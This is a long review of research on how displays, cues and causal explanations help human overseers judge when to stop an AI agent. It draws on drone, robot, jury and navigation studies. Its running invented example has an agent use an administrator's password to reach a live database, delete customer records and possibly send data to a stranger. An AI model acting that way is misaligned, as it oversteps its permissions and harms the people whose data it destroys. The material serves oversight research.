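In *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024) tested whether cues help untrained people choose the right action. They recruited 400 people online and assigned 80 to each of five designs. Each person watched ten videos, drawn from 20 scenarios, in which a simulated drone flew by itself for 20 to 30 seconds and then ran into trouble. A beep announced a takeover request, an automated system's signal that a person must take control. The video continued for ten seconds, and the participant then had seven seconds to choose among four changes of direction and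 two ways of landing.

Everyone saw the same icons around the drone's camera picture. They showed altitude, wind speed, battery level, the state of the propellers, whether the drone could land where it was, and so on. The designs differed in how they pointed to the reason for the request:

- a beep alone
- a beep and highlighted icons
- a beep, highlighted icons and a spoken sentence
- a beep, highlighted icons and spoken fragments
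- a beep and a spoken sentence, with each icon lighting up when the voice mentioned it

In one scenario, the drone was flying high in strong wind with a mountain ahead. Someone who noticed only the mountain might send the drone up to avoid it. But the instructions had explained that wind is stronger higher up, so someone who noticed the wind and altitude icons could work out that the drone should go down.

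Across all 20 scenarios, people chose a correct action 48.74% of the time with the beep alone, 51.32% with highlighted icons, and 57.32% with highlighted icons and a spoken sentence. The researchers tested statistical significance only on 13 scenarios, which they selected after looking at the results. In those 13, people who heard the sentence did significantly better than people with the beep alone or only the highlighted icons.

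| | All 20 scenarios | 13 selected scenarios | 7 excluded scenarios (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beep alone | 48.74% | 48.74% | 49% |
| Highlighted icons | 51.32% | 56.86% | 41% |
| Highlighted icons and spoken sentence | 57.32% | 67.63% | 38% |

The researchers excluded five scenarios in which people seemed to notice the problem but chose the wrong remedy, and two in which the landing options were unclear. Excluding them is reasonable for testing whether cues help people notice a problem, but an overseer also has to choose the right intervention, so all 20 scenarios matter here. The estimates in the last column are calculated from the other two columns, assuming every scenario received about the same number of answers. They suggest that the cues made people less accurate in the excluded scenarios. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper gives the same figure for the beep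 in both sets of scenarios, which could be a coincidence or a misprint.

In the five scenarios with the wrong remedy, the drone had a damaged propeller or camera, faced an obstacle ahead, and couldn't land where it was. Many people still chose to land immediately, although an icon showed that landing was impossible and the instructions had told them to land only if they could. The software didn't highlight or mention that icon because it highlighted only the signs that had led to the takeover request. Gundappa and colleagues think this may be why people overlooked it, but they didn't track eye movements, so they can't tell whether some people saw the icon and ignored it. They suggest that future designs also highlight the signs relevant to what to do next.

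The participants' ratings fit this explanation. People who heard the sentence were more confident that they had recognised the critical situation than people who heard only the beep. They didn't find the solution significantly more obvious, and several participants said they would have liked a hint about what to do.

It isn't clear why the spoken sentence helped, since it contained the same information as the highlighted icons. People may have had less to interpret, because the altitude icon gave a number of metres while the voice said "very high altitude", which is already a judgement. They may also have benefited from being able to listen to the reason while watching the video. No group heard the sentence without seeing highlighted icons, so the experiment can't show whether speech alone would have the same effect.

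Participants took about three seconds to choose, whether they had the beep alone, highlighted icons or the spoken sentence as well. Cues may still save time, because the clock started only after the ten-second warning, so someone who understood the problem after two seconds still had to wait for the other eight. The researchers also didn't ask people to answer as fast as they could. The experiment therefore shows that cues can improve a decision when people have ten seconds to take them in, but it doesn't show whether cues would help someone who has only three.

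The same wait makes it hard to judge the shorter messages. "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude" took 3.2 seconds to say, and "Strong wind! High altitude!" took 2.1. People who heard full sentences chose correctly somewhat more often, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.068), and response times were nearly the same. When each icon lit up as the voice mentioned it, people were slightly less accurate and slightly slower than when the icons lit up at once, but both differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may want to see information as soon as it is available and look at it in their own order.

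### What a highlight can hide

Highlighting some signs can make people miss others. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) measured this by tracking people's eyes as they inspected pictures of chocolate moulds. Each mould held 81 bars, and participants had five seconds to decide whether any was faulty. Participants first read whether a simulated AI system had found a fault. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed location of the fault.

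The second of the two experiments had 30 participants and used only faults that were hard to see. The box reduced errors from 32.7% to 1.9% when it marked the real fault, but increased them from 29.3% to 54.1% when it marked an intact bar and the fault was elsewhere. With a misplaced box, people searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box, and they looked at the real fault in 54% of trials, down from 75%. Many of the extra errors therefore probably happened because people stopped searching too early, not because they saw the fault and dismissed it.

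Across all trials, the boxes still reduced errors from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average decision time from 3.4 seconds to 2.2. On the faulty moulds that the AI system had correctly reported, a correct box prevented about 31 errors per 100 trials and a misplaced one caused about 25. At those rates, boxes would prevent more errors than they caused if at least 45% of them marked the right place, assuming that people relied on them to the same extent.

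Müller and colleagues cite similar results from mammography, luggage screening and endoscopic surgery. In one study of X-ray images, marking a suspicious area with a closed circle instead of a dashed one made people better at finding tumours inside it but worse at finding tumours outside it. Making a highlight more eye-catching can therefore increase both its benefits and its drawbacks.

The boxes that caused errors were wrong, but the propeller highlighted in the drone experiment was damaged. Even an accurate cue can evidently mislead people if it suggests an action that another sign rules out. Designers should therefore ask what an overseer is most likely to do after seeing a cue, and also show any sign that this would be a mistake.

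### A cue display for the deletion

In the invented deletion example, software could monitor dozens of signals, including the database address, the login, the type of command, the number of records, the time since the last backup and the load on the server. A sensible rule would be to show only those that differ from what the task requires and could change the overseer's decision. That might leave three:

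| | Now | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Live | Test |
| Records to delete | 48,000 | About 300 |
| Backup | None | Required |

The backup line matters for the same reason as the landing icon. An overseer who saw only the first two lines might assume the company could restore the records later, and let the command run while checking with a colleague. The third line shows that the company couldn't restore them. By the same rule, the explanation omits the administrator's password, which wouldn't change the decision to stop.

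This display takes about 3 seconds to read, one second more than the original cue. The experienced overseer who would have acted after 17 seconds now acts after 18, still before the records disappear at 20. Three more lines of the same length would add about 3 seconds, and she would act too late.

The display still leaves her to work out that the live database holds customers' records, whether someone changed the task on purpose, how the agent got in, and whether to press stop.

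### When cues are enough

Cues are quick to read, and an overseer can check whether they are accurate. She can look up which database the agent is connected to, and a tool for coding agents can link a warning to the log entry it is based on. A claim about why the agent did something is much harder to check.

In some studies, highlighting helped less skilled people most, although the recognition-primed decision model predicts that experts will gain the most from cues. According to Müller and colleagues, marks on mammograms helped less able readers but made the most able ones perform worse. Less experienced luggage screeners also benefited more than experienced ones. In those tasks, the hard part is often finding the target. A mark tells a weaker reader where to look, while a stronger reader might have found the tumour anyway and may now search the rest of the image less carefully.

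Experts should do better than novices when a cue is easy to find but hard for a newcomer to interpret, as "live database" is. They should also do better when there are too many readings to search in the time available. These are predictions, because neither the takeover experiment nor the chocolate experiments compared experts with novices.

A more serious limit is that a display can show only the signs that somebody decided to monitor, so it can miss new kinds of failure. Suppose the agent deletes exactly the 300 test records it was supposed to, from the right database and after making a backup, but first sends a copy to a stranger. None of the three lines would show anything wrong, and the overseer might conclude that all is well. The chocolate experiments offer slight evidence of such false reassurance. People approved intact moulds faster when they knew that the system could draw boxes,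 even though no box appeared. When the system missed a fault, their error rate rose from 43.1% to 50.9% in the second experiment, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

Comparing what the agent does with what the task should involve covers some of these gaps. The warning "48,000 instead of about 300" would appear whether the agent had opened the wrong database, misread a date or made a typing error, so the designer doesn't have to foresee the specific mistake. The designer still has to decide how large a difference should trigger a warning. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar failures but also interrupts the overseer more often when nothing is wrong.

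## Explanations that tell a causal story

The three-line display for the deletion shows an overseer that something is wrong, but not how it came about. A narrative explanation connects events and causes to explain how the agent came to act as it does. In this case, it would trace the deletion back to the refused login. People find such accounts easy to follow and remember, but also easy to believe, which is a problem when an account is wrong or incomplete.

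### Why people look for stories

In a trial, each witness covers only part of what happened, and the prosecution and the defence may describe the same minute days apart. In 1988, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed the story model, in which jurors cope by building a story of what happened and then choosing the verdict that fits it best.

OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011), an article in an online magazine about the psychology of fiction, describes an experiment in which researchers turned the evidence from a real murder trial into 119 statements. Some belonged to the prosecution's story of murder, some to the defence's story of self-defence, and some to both or neither. The researchers varied only the order of the statements. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's came witness by witness, 78% of participants voted guilty.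 When the two orders were swapped, 31% did.

In the other experiment, participants gave a verdict and then took a surprise memory test. Those who had voted guilty remembered more of the prosecution's statements. They also falsely remembered reading more statements that followed from the prosecution's story. Those who had voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story. An overseer who accepts an agent's account might likewise remember a backup that the agent never made, because a sensible clean-up would include one.

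Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, set out what makes jurors accept a story and feel sure of it:

- Coverage: the story accounts for most of the evidence.
- Coherence: it doesn't contradict itself or the evidence, it fits what people know about the world, and it has no missing parts.
- Uniqueness: no other coherent story explains the same evidence.

At Simpson's murder trial, the prosecution told a single chronological story. The defence told several, including one in which the police planted blood and another in which careless technicians contaminated the samples. According to the model, none of the defence's stories had to be the most convincing, because a second coherent story should make people less sure of the first.

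A false story can do well on all three. In *Narrative, Truth, and Trial*, Griffin questions how much constructing a narrative helps a court find accurate facts, and argues that the story model leaves out other ways trials get at the truth. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington warn that jurors give too much weight to a story's consistency and plausibility and too little to the credibility of its sources. This is a particular worry with AI agents, because the source of the story is often the agent under suspicion.

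Experience may help. Hastie and Pennington also watched four trial judges work through two of the cases they had given to mock jurors. The judges built stories too, but they looked early on for the facts that would decide the verdict, and they spent much more time on credibility. They often finished by matching the case to one they already knew, such as "a typical barroom brawl", much as the fire commanders recognised fires. But four judges is a very small sample, and the researchers call this a pilot investigation.

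### How a story directs attention

In 2006, Gary Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman introduced *Data-Frame Theory*, which is broader than the recognition-primed decision model Klein also developed. It describes how people make sense of events as "fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data". A frame is any structure that links and explains pieces of information, such as a story, map, script or plan.

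The frame affects which data a person notices, and surprising data can make the person change the frame. The commander at the plastics factory changed his frame when the smoke didn't turn white. *FOCUS*, a report by Sieck, Klein and colleagues on military uses of the theory, concluded that their data appeared to support it, though Klein was testing his own idea.

A narrative explanation influences what the overseer checks. Suppose the display reads, "The test database refused the login, so the agent used a different password." The overseer will probably check which password it was and what it opens. If the display instead reads, "The agent found many more old records than last month, so this clean-up is larger than usual," she will probably look at the dates of the records and may never check the name of the database. Both explanations could be true of the same run, but only the first leads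 her to discover that the agent is working in the wrong database.

People readily adopt a frame. *Misleading Ourselves* (2024), a paper on disinformation, quotes a remark by Klein and his colleagues that "people are explanation machines", who find connections even where there are none. An overseer who gets only cues will therefore probably make up her own story. The choice is often between the designer's story and hers, which may be worse.

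### The robot in the kitchen

The best evidence for causal explanations comes from *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021), which simulated a robot trying to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot failed each time, for example because another object hid the carton or the carton was out of reach. People with no special knowledge of robots then had to say what had gone wrong and how to fix it.

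The researchers compared five conditions. These are their examples for an object that the robot couldn't see, with the last two slightly shortened:

| What participants learned | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (no explanation) |
| Failed action | Robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and context | Robot could not find the object because the object is hidden from view. |
| Failed action and history | The robot finished scanning here but could not find the object. |
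| Failed action, context and history | The robot finished scanning here but could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |

"History" meant only the last successful step. Each of these accounts is one sentence long, and the longest, at 24 words in the original, takes about six seconds to read.

Das and her colleagues recruited 80 people online. Participants first diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with whatever explanation their group received. The researchers excluded ten people who had made no mistakes before seeing any explanation, and measured how much each of the other 70 improved.

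People who learned the context got better at identifying the cause than people with no explanation (p = 0.001) and people who learned only about actions (p = 0.014). They also got better at identifying the remedy than people with no explanation (p = 0.007). History helped with both causes and remedies compared with no explanation. But the results for remedies were weaker, and the broader tests of whether context or history made a difference to identifying remedies were not significant.

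The full sentence was especially useful for internal failures that nobody could have seen by looking at the kitchen, such as a fault in the robot's navigation software. For these failures, it improved people's answers about both the cause and the remedy. This is encouraging for software agents, because almost all their failures are invisible unless a display shows them.

In a second experiment, a language model wrote the sentences, and the robot worked in an office that wasn't in the model's training data. The 41 participants identified causes about as well with the model's sentences as with the researchers' sentences, and much better than with none. The benefit of the model's sentences for identifying remedies was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

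These experiments show that one true sentence about a cause can help a novice, but they leave out much of what makes intervention hard. The robot had already stopped, so participants knew something was wrong, and they had no time limit. They also never had to leave a working robot alone, so the experiments did not measure needless stops. The sentences with context came close to stating the answer, because someone who reads that the object is hidden from view has little left to work out about the cause. Finding the remedy took an extra step, and the evidence that the sentences helped with that step was weaker.

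It is also unclear whether the narrative part of the sentence helped much. "The object is hidden from view" is a single fact about the scene that could serve as a cue on its own. With only 13 to 15 people per group, Das and her colleagues report no significant advantage of the full sentence over context without history. Their results therefore support telling people why an action failed more strongly than they support telling people what led up to it.

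Their sentences were also accurate and easy to understand, and participants had good reason to read them critically because they knew the robot had failed. An overseer of a running agent has no such guarantees. She may get a false story, misread a true one, or read a true one correctly and find it so reassuring that she stops checking. These problems need different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately.

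### False stories

AI models can write out their reasoning step by step before answering, and many products show users some of this text. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice mistakes in it. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's reasoning and judgement about whether somebody's behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction, or adding an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

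| Reasoning | Said there was an error | d' (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

About a third of participants missed an invented detail, even though they could compare the reasoning with the picture and the description and were asked directly about errors. An overseer who isn't looking for false statements might well miss more. Participants who missed an error trusted the model about as much as those who read intact reasoning (3.1 and 3.2 on a seven-point scale), while those who noticed one rated their trust at 2.0.

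Participants were also less likely to report an error when the reasoning sounded confident. When it used phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% reported one, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for cautious wording. These averages seem to include the intact reasoning, so a confident tone may have made people less willing to report errors in general, not only worse at spotting real ones. Either effect could lead an overseer to miss a rare mistake.

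Moral judgements about pictures differ greatly from database commands, where there is usually a clear fact to check. Checking the facts is also the obvious remedy for false stories. A program can compare the sentence "the agent made a backup" with the backup records before anyone reads it. A claim about why the agent acted is much harder to check, since the log may record what the agent did but not what caused it to.

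### True records that people misread

People can misjudge which steps in a model's reasoning led to which, even when the display shows the model's actual reasoning text, unedited. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) measured which sentences depended on earlier ones. They took reasoning texts that two AI models had written for primary-school maths problems, removed one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed a lot, it depended on the removed one.

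Then 80 people, all with university degrees, tried to work out these dependencies. Each of the 50 questions marked a sentence and offered four earlier ones, only one of which had affected it. Participants also saw how the marked sentence would have begun without the correct one. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best participant scored 48%.

People typically spent 44 seconds on a question, and those who took longer on a question were no more likely to get it right. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants picked the same sentence, but that sentence was the right one only about 40% of the time. A second overseer's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the first overseer read the text correctly.

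One question shows why the task was so hard. The problem said that James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model started its next sentence differently. A sensible reader might instead choose the earlier sentence that repeats the numbers.

This test of understanding seems rather severe. The original problem already contained the 60 metres, which is probably why removing the repetition made no difference, and a change in the model's next sentence needn't change its final answer. An overseer needs to know why the agent took an action, such as opening the live database, and rarely needs to know which phrase led to another. Still, the experiment shows that a reading can seem obvious to many people and be wrong, even on problems much simpler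 than those most agents work on. People scored 38% on texts from DeepSeek-R1 but 21% on texts from Qwen-3, so experience with one model may not carry over to the next.

One reply is that models produce these texts because doing so improves their answers, not to inform readers, so a version designed for people might be easier to interpret. Schröppel (2026) tried this with maths problems in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, having a model break its solution into self-contained steps, each with a goal, its assumptions and a partial result. Users could click on a step to see which earlier ones it relied on, and correct the exact step where they found a mistake.

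He compared this with ordinary step-by-step solutions in an experiment where 80 people each checked four solutions, two of which were wrong. People who got the new format found it easier to use and more useful. But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for people who got the ordinary format, and they did worse at getting the wrong solutions corrected (36% against 60%). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second comes from only 37 people, so the new format may not have done any harm, but it clearly didn't produce the improvement that users felt.

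Length may be part of the reason, as Schröppel suggests. His solutions were about three times as long as the ordinary ones, because each step repeated the information needed to check it. The model also wrote the links between steps itself, so they may not match the kind of dependence that Levy and colleagues measured. An overseer with minutes to spare might still benefit from a better layout, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that someone with 20 seconds would.

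### True stories that reassure

Even an accurate causal story can do harm. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) found in *Hidden Conflicts* that people were worse at detecting an inconsistency after they had explained it. The explanation led them to treat a general statement as a rule with exceptions, so the case that broke the rule no longer seemed to contradict it.

This could happen with the deletion. The instruction was to use only the test database, so an overseer who sees "live database" notices the conflict at once. But if she reads that the test database had refused the login, she may start to treat the instruction as "use the test database unless it isn't working" and see the agent's action as a reasonable way around a technical problem. In Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's studies, however, people produced the explanations themselves. Reading someone else's explanation may have a weaker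 effect.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations written by an AI model. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a certain level. All saw the person's details and the model's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three quarters also got a short explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

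None of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy. People followed the model's prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and the increase came largely from cases in which the model was wrong. A story made up of true facts can easily support a wrong prediction. For example, a student who studies for ten hours a week and has never failed a class may still fail this one. Participants could see all the same facts in a table, but the explanation added an interpretation of them.

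For a human overseer, this would be over-reliance, and mainly a change in response bias. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people's answers, even though timing began only after the full text appeared on the screen. The recorded times therefore leave out most of the reading, which an overseer would also have to do in an emergency.

The reasoning with missing steps in Park and colleagues' experiment is another example. Only 39% of people noticed that something important was missing, because there was no false statement to catch. In 27.5% of those cases, the participant both missed the gap and strongly agreed with or trusted the model. Park and colleagues also examined untampered reasoning from six AI models and found that missing steps were the most common fault, appearing in 56% to 68% of the texts. The explanation "The test login failed, so the agent connected with another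 account and found the old records" is also true, but it leaves out which database the other account opens.

AI overseers may react differently. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five language models as overseers. The models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, using customer reviews as evidence. Some recommendations came with a trace, a record of the steps the recommending system had supposedly taken. For bad recommendations, the most detailed traces falsely listed the unmet requirement as verified.

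The overseer models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the trace, but they rejected more of the good ones when traces were more detailed. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they were about, the models wrongly rejected 39% of good recommendations without a trace and 60% with a detailed one. Their ability to tell good recommendations from bad barely changed (d' was 2.4 without a trace and 2.7 with one), but they rejected recommendations more readily (c fell from −0.94 to −1.59). Naming the restaurant in each review reduced the false alarms, but they still rose as the traces became more detailed. Two Claude models changed little, while one version of Qwen went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to rejecting 96%.

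More false alarms can be acceptable if missed errors do enough harm. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, the detailed trace is worth using only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. If one action in a hundred is bad, as in the example of Ana and Ben, a missed error would have to be roughly 1,500 times as harmful, assuming the same rates.

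Human overseers became more accepting in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, so we can't assume that they would become more suspicious, as the models did. The models also always had the evidence that exposed each bad recommendation in front of them, while an overseer with 20 seconds may not have found it yet. In both experiments, added explanation changed how readily the overseer accepted an answer, without much change in how well the overseer judged it.

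The story model suggests that if a single coherent story makes people confident, a second one should make them less so. A display could counter reassurance by saying, "Either the clean-up is larger than usual, or the agent is in the wrong database", and giving the evidence for each. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) proposes similar software, based on Klein's theory, that would pick out evidence, suggest several hypotheses, and score each one against the evidence. Its main example is the diagnosis of skin cancer, where a doctor can take time to compare. Two stories take longer to read than one, so this approach suits an overseer who has already paused the agent better than one who is still deciding whether to pause it.

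### Cues against stories

No timed experiment seems to have given some overseers cues and others a causal story about the same failure, then compared how fast and how well they intervened. One may exist, perhaps in aviation or process control, but none of the experiments described here makes that comparison. Das and colleagues compared different amounts of causal information without a time limit. Marusich and colleagues measured time but had no group with cues. In the drone takeover experiment, the spoken reason included the wind and the altitude but not how the drone had got there, so it was closer to a spoken cue.

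Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run on recorded agent failures. Some participants would see only the important signs, others a story containing the same facts, and others both. They would have 10, 20 or 60 seconds. Half of the actions should be harmless, so that researchers can calculate d' and c. A few of the stories should be false or leave out something important, because using only true, complete stories would make stories look better than they are. Participants should include novices and experts.

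Until somebody does this, the case for either rests on indirect evidence and some arithmetic. In the invented deletion example, the experienced overseer saved the records with the original cue but not with the seven-second story. The newcomer took 24 seconds with that cue. If the story cut her understanding time to 4 seconds, as it did for the expert, she would take 21 seconds. That is better than with the bare cue, but still one second too late to save the records.

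A one-sentence story, like those in the robot experiment, might be quick enough. "Test login failed; agent used an administrator's password that opens live customer data" takes a little over 3 seconds to read. If the newcomer then needs 5 seconds to understand the situation, her total is a little over 18 seconds, and she saves the records. But the cue that added "real customers' records, cannot be restored" would have worked just as well. To act in time, she needs to know what the live database contains more than how the agent got there.

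The causal story matters much more once she has pressed pause. The kitchen robot had also stopped when explanations of causes helped people find the remedy. While the agent is paused, no more records are affected as she reads the story, whether that takes 7 seconds or 70. She has to decide whether to give the agent a working test login, withdraw the administrator's password, or find out what else the agent has done with it. The cue display has no information about the password. Without the story, she might fix the login, let the agent resume, and leave it with access to every customer record the company has.

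## Situation awareness and explanations of what the agent will do next

A causal explanation helps the overseer repair things after she has paused the agent. To decide whether to pause it, she needs to know what it is about to do. A projection states or displays this, along with what is likely to follow. If she knows only that the agent is connected to the live database, she can't tell whether it is about to read one record or delete all of them.

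Research on projections is part of a larger body of work on transparency, which is how much of an agent's state, reasons and plans its display shows the operator. Much of this work assumes that people intervene better when they know more about what an agent is doing. Several experiments allow at least a rough check of that assumption.

### A model of what to show

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the model that researchers have used most. It has three levels, which correspond to the three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, comprehending and projecting):

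- Level 1: the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes
- Level 2: its reasons for that action and the constraints it considered
- Level 3: the outcome it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions

Each level of situation awareness builds on the one below, so a person has to perceive a situation before she can foresee how it will develop. The levels of the transparency model don't depend on each other like this. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. In the deletion example, that would mean showing the projection and leaving out the story. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review of the early experiments, Bhaskara (2017) pointed out that nobody had yet tested this suggestion.

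Some engineers call a system "transparent" when it runs so smoothly that its user doesn't notice it, which is the opposite of making its workings visible. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers deliberately made one automatic flight-control function invisible to pilots. That function contributed to two fatal crashes.

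Researchers disagree about how well the model has held up. In a later review, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, several of its developers (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) call it an effective tool for shared understanding and well-judged trust. Skraaning and colleagues think it premature to call the model validated, and point out that designers have put the same kind of information at different levels in different displays. Comparing what each display showed is therefore safer than comparing levels.

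### Freezing a simulation to measure awareness

Researchers often measure awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They stop a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blank the screen so the operator can't look anything up, and ask factual questions. In the deletion example, they might ask which database the agent was using, whose records it had selected, and what would happen in the next 20 seconds.

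Freezing the simulation to ask questions disrupts the task. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that interruptions distract people, add stress and make failure more likely. The questions may also give hints, since someone who has just had to name the database will probably look for its name when the simulation resumes. A freeze also gives people time to think, which makes it hard to measure how fast they would have intervened without it.

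Less disruptive methods also have drawbacks. Researchers can send questions as messages during the task, but the operator can then check the screen before answering. They can also ask operators to rate their own awareness afterwards. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, one of which used both SAGAT and self-ratings. In that experiment, transparency improved awareness as measured by SAGAT but had no effect on the self-ratings. The reviewers suggest that such ratings may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than awareness itself.

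In a SAGAT experiment described by Bhaskara, Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) had people monitor a robot travelling with a squad of soldiers, and paused the simulation when the robot met an obstacle. People who saw the robot's state, reasons and predicted outcomes scored higher on questions about comprehension and projection than people who saw only its state and reasons. When the display also showed how uncertain the predictions were, scores were not significantly different from those with the simpler displays. The predictions seem to have helped people understand the present as well as the future, but participants only had to watch the robot, not stop it.

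### Rejecting an agent's bad plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the decisions participants made while directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

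Each participant used each of three displays for eight missions. The first showed only the plans. The second added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The third also showed what the agent was unsure of, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed." According to Bhaskara, people correctly rejected 67% of the bad recommendations when they saw reasons, 12 percentage points more than when they saw only the plans. They rejected 81% when they also saw the uncertainty. Neither workload nor response time increased.

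Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied over-reliance, which they call complacent behaviour. In their first experiment, 60 people supervised a simulated three-vehicle convoy while watching camera pictures for threats and answering messages from a commander. An agent suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. The commander's messages included the information needed to spot the wrong ones, such as news that a danger on the original route had cleared.

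One group of 20 saw only that the agent recommended a change. A second group also saw the reason, such as "Dense Fog", and a third saw the reason and how many hours old the report was. On average, people accepted 3.25 of the six bad suggestions when they saw no reason, 1.14 when they saw the reason, and 2.65 when they saw both the reason and the report's age. All three groups took about eight seconds to decide, but they were under little time pressure because the simulation paused once they had acknowledged the suggestion.

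The published averages are enough to estimate sensitivity (d') and response bias (c) for both experiments, counting the rejection of a bad plan as a hit:

| | Bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: plans only | 55% | 24% | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| Vehicles: reasons | 67% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.34 |
| Vehicles: reasons and uncertainty | 81% | 11% | 2.1 | 0.17 |
| Convoy: suggestion only | 46% | 5% | 1.5 | 0.86 |
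| Convoy: reason | 81% | 10% | 2.2 | 0.21 |
| Convoy: reason and age of report | 56% | 5% | 1.8 | 0.73 |

These figures are rough because d' calculated from a group's average can differ from the average of each person's d'. In the vehicle experiment, reasons helped people tell good plans from bad ones but made little difference to how readily they rejected plans. In the convoy experiment, reasons seem to have helped people tell good suggestions from bad ones and also made them readier to reject suggestions. People caught many more bad suggestions and may also have rejected a few more good ones, though the difference for good suggestions was not statistically significant.

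The reasons probably helped because people could compare them with other information. A person who reads that the agent is trying to avoid fog, and has just heard from the commander that the fog has cleared, can see that the agent is using old information. Without the reason, she would have to work out which danger the agent is reacting to.

It is less clear why information about doubt helped in one experiment and did harm in the other. The sentence about fog and speed names a specific weakness in the plan, but an operator shown the age of a report must judge whether, say, four-hour-old fog still matters. Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity encouraged people to go along with the agent. If so, a display should state what the doubt means for the decision, such as "fog may have cleared."

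In a second experiment, the map also showed dangers on the agent's suggested route. Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, reports that people now rejected more of the agent's suggestions, whether or not they saw its reasons, and the reasons had little effect on complacent behaviour. Knowing more about the roads apparently gave people some of the benefit they had previously got from the agent's reasons.

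Both agents were wrong at least a third of the time, so participants had good reason to check them. An overseer has much less reason to read the explanations of an agent that fails once in a thousand actions. In the vehicle experiment, the displayed reasons and uncertainties were also always accurate, even when the plan was bad.

### Ship navigators

In 12 of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, the participants were not experts in the task, and most were students or local volunteers. A later experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues is valuable because it used professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, 34 ship navigators interpreted information from a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and shallow water.

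The doctoral thesis containing this work, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes observing and interviewing 11 navigators to find out what they need to know, then designing the displays in workshops with five. Klein recommended much the same approach in 1993.

The experiment used 16 traffic situations of varying complexity and four levels of transparency. The levels differed in how much of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data they showed. With more transparency, the navigators' situation awareness improved and their mental workload did not rise. They normally understood less in complex traffic, but transparency removed this disadvantage on comprehension questions.

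However, the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise caution in time-critical uses. This fits the suggestion that a hurried operator should see the action and its outcome without the reasons. But the navigators' task was to interpret the system, so the study didn't test whether they would have taken over at the right moment.

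### Three nuclear-plant studies

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three studies with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. In the first two, the automation controlled individual parts of the plant and included features such as controllers and protections that act on a single component. The more transparent displays showed this activity next to the relevant component, and the second study added spoken messages.

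According to van de Merwe and colleagues' summary, transparency in these two studies helped crews respond faster to disturbances, detect more deviations and achieve more of their goals. The crews also found the task less complex. They rated their own awareness higher only in the second study, where the spoken messages gave the reason equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

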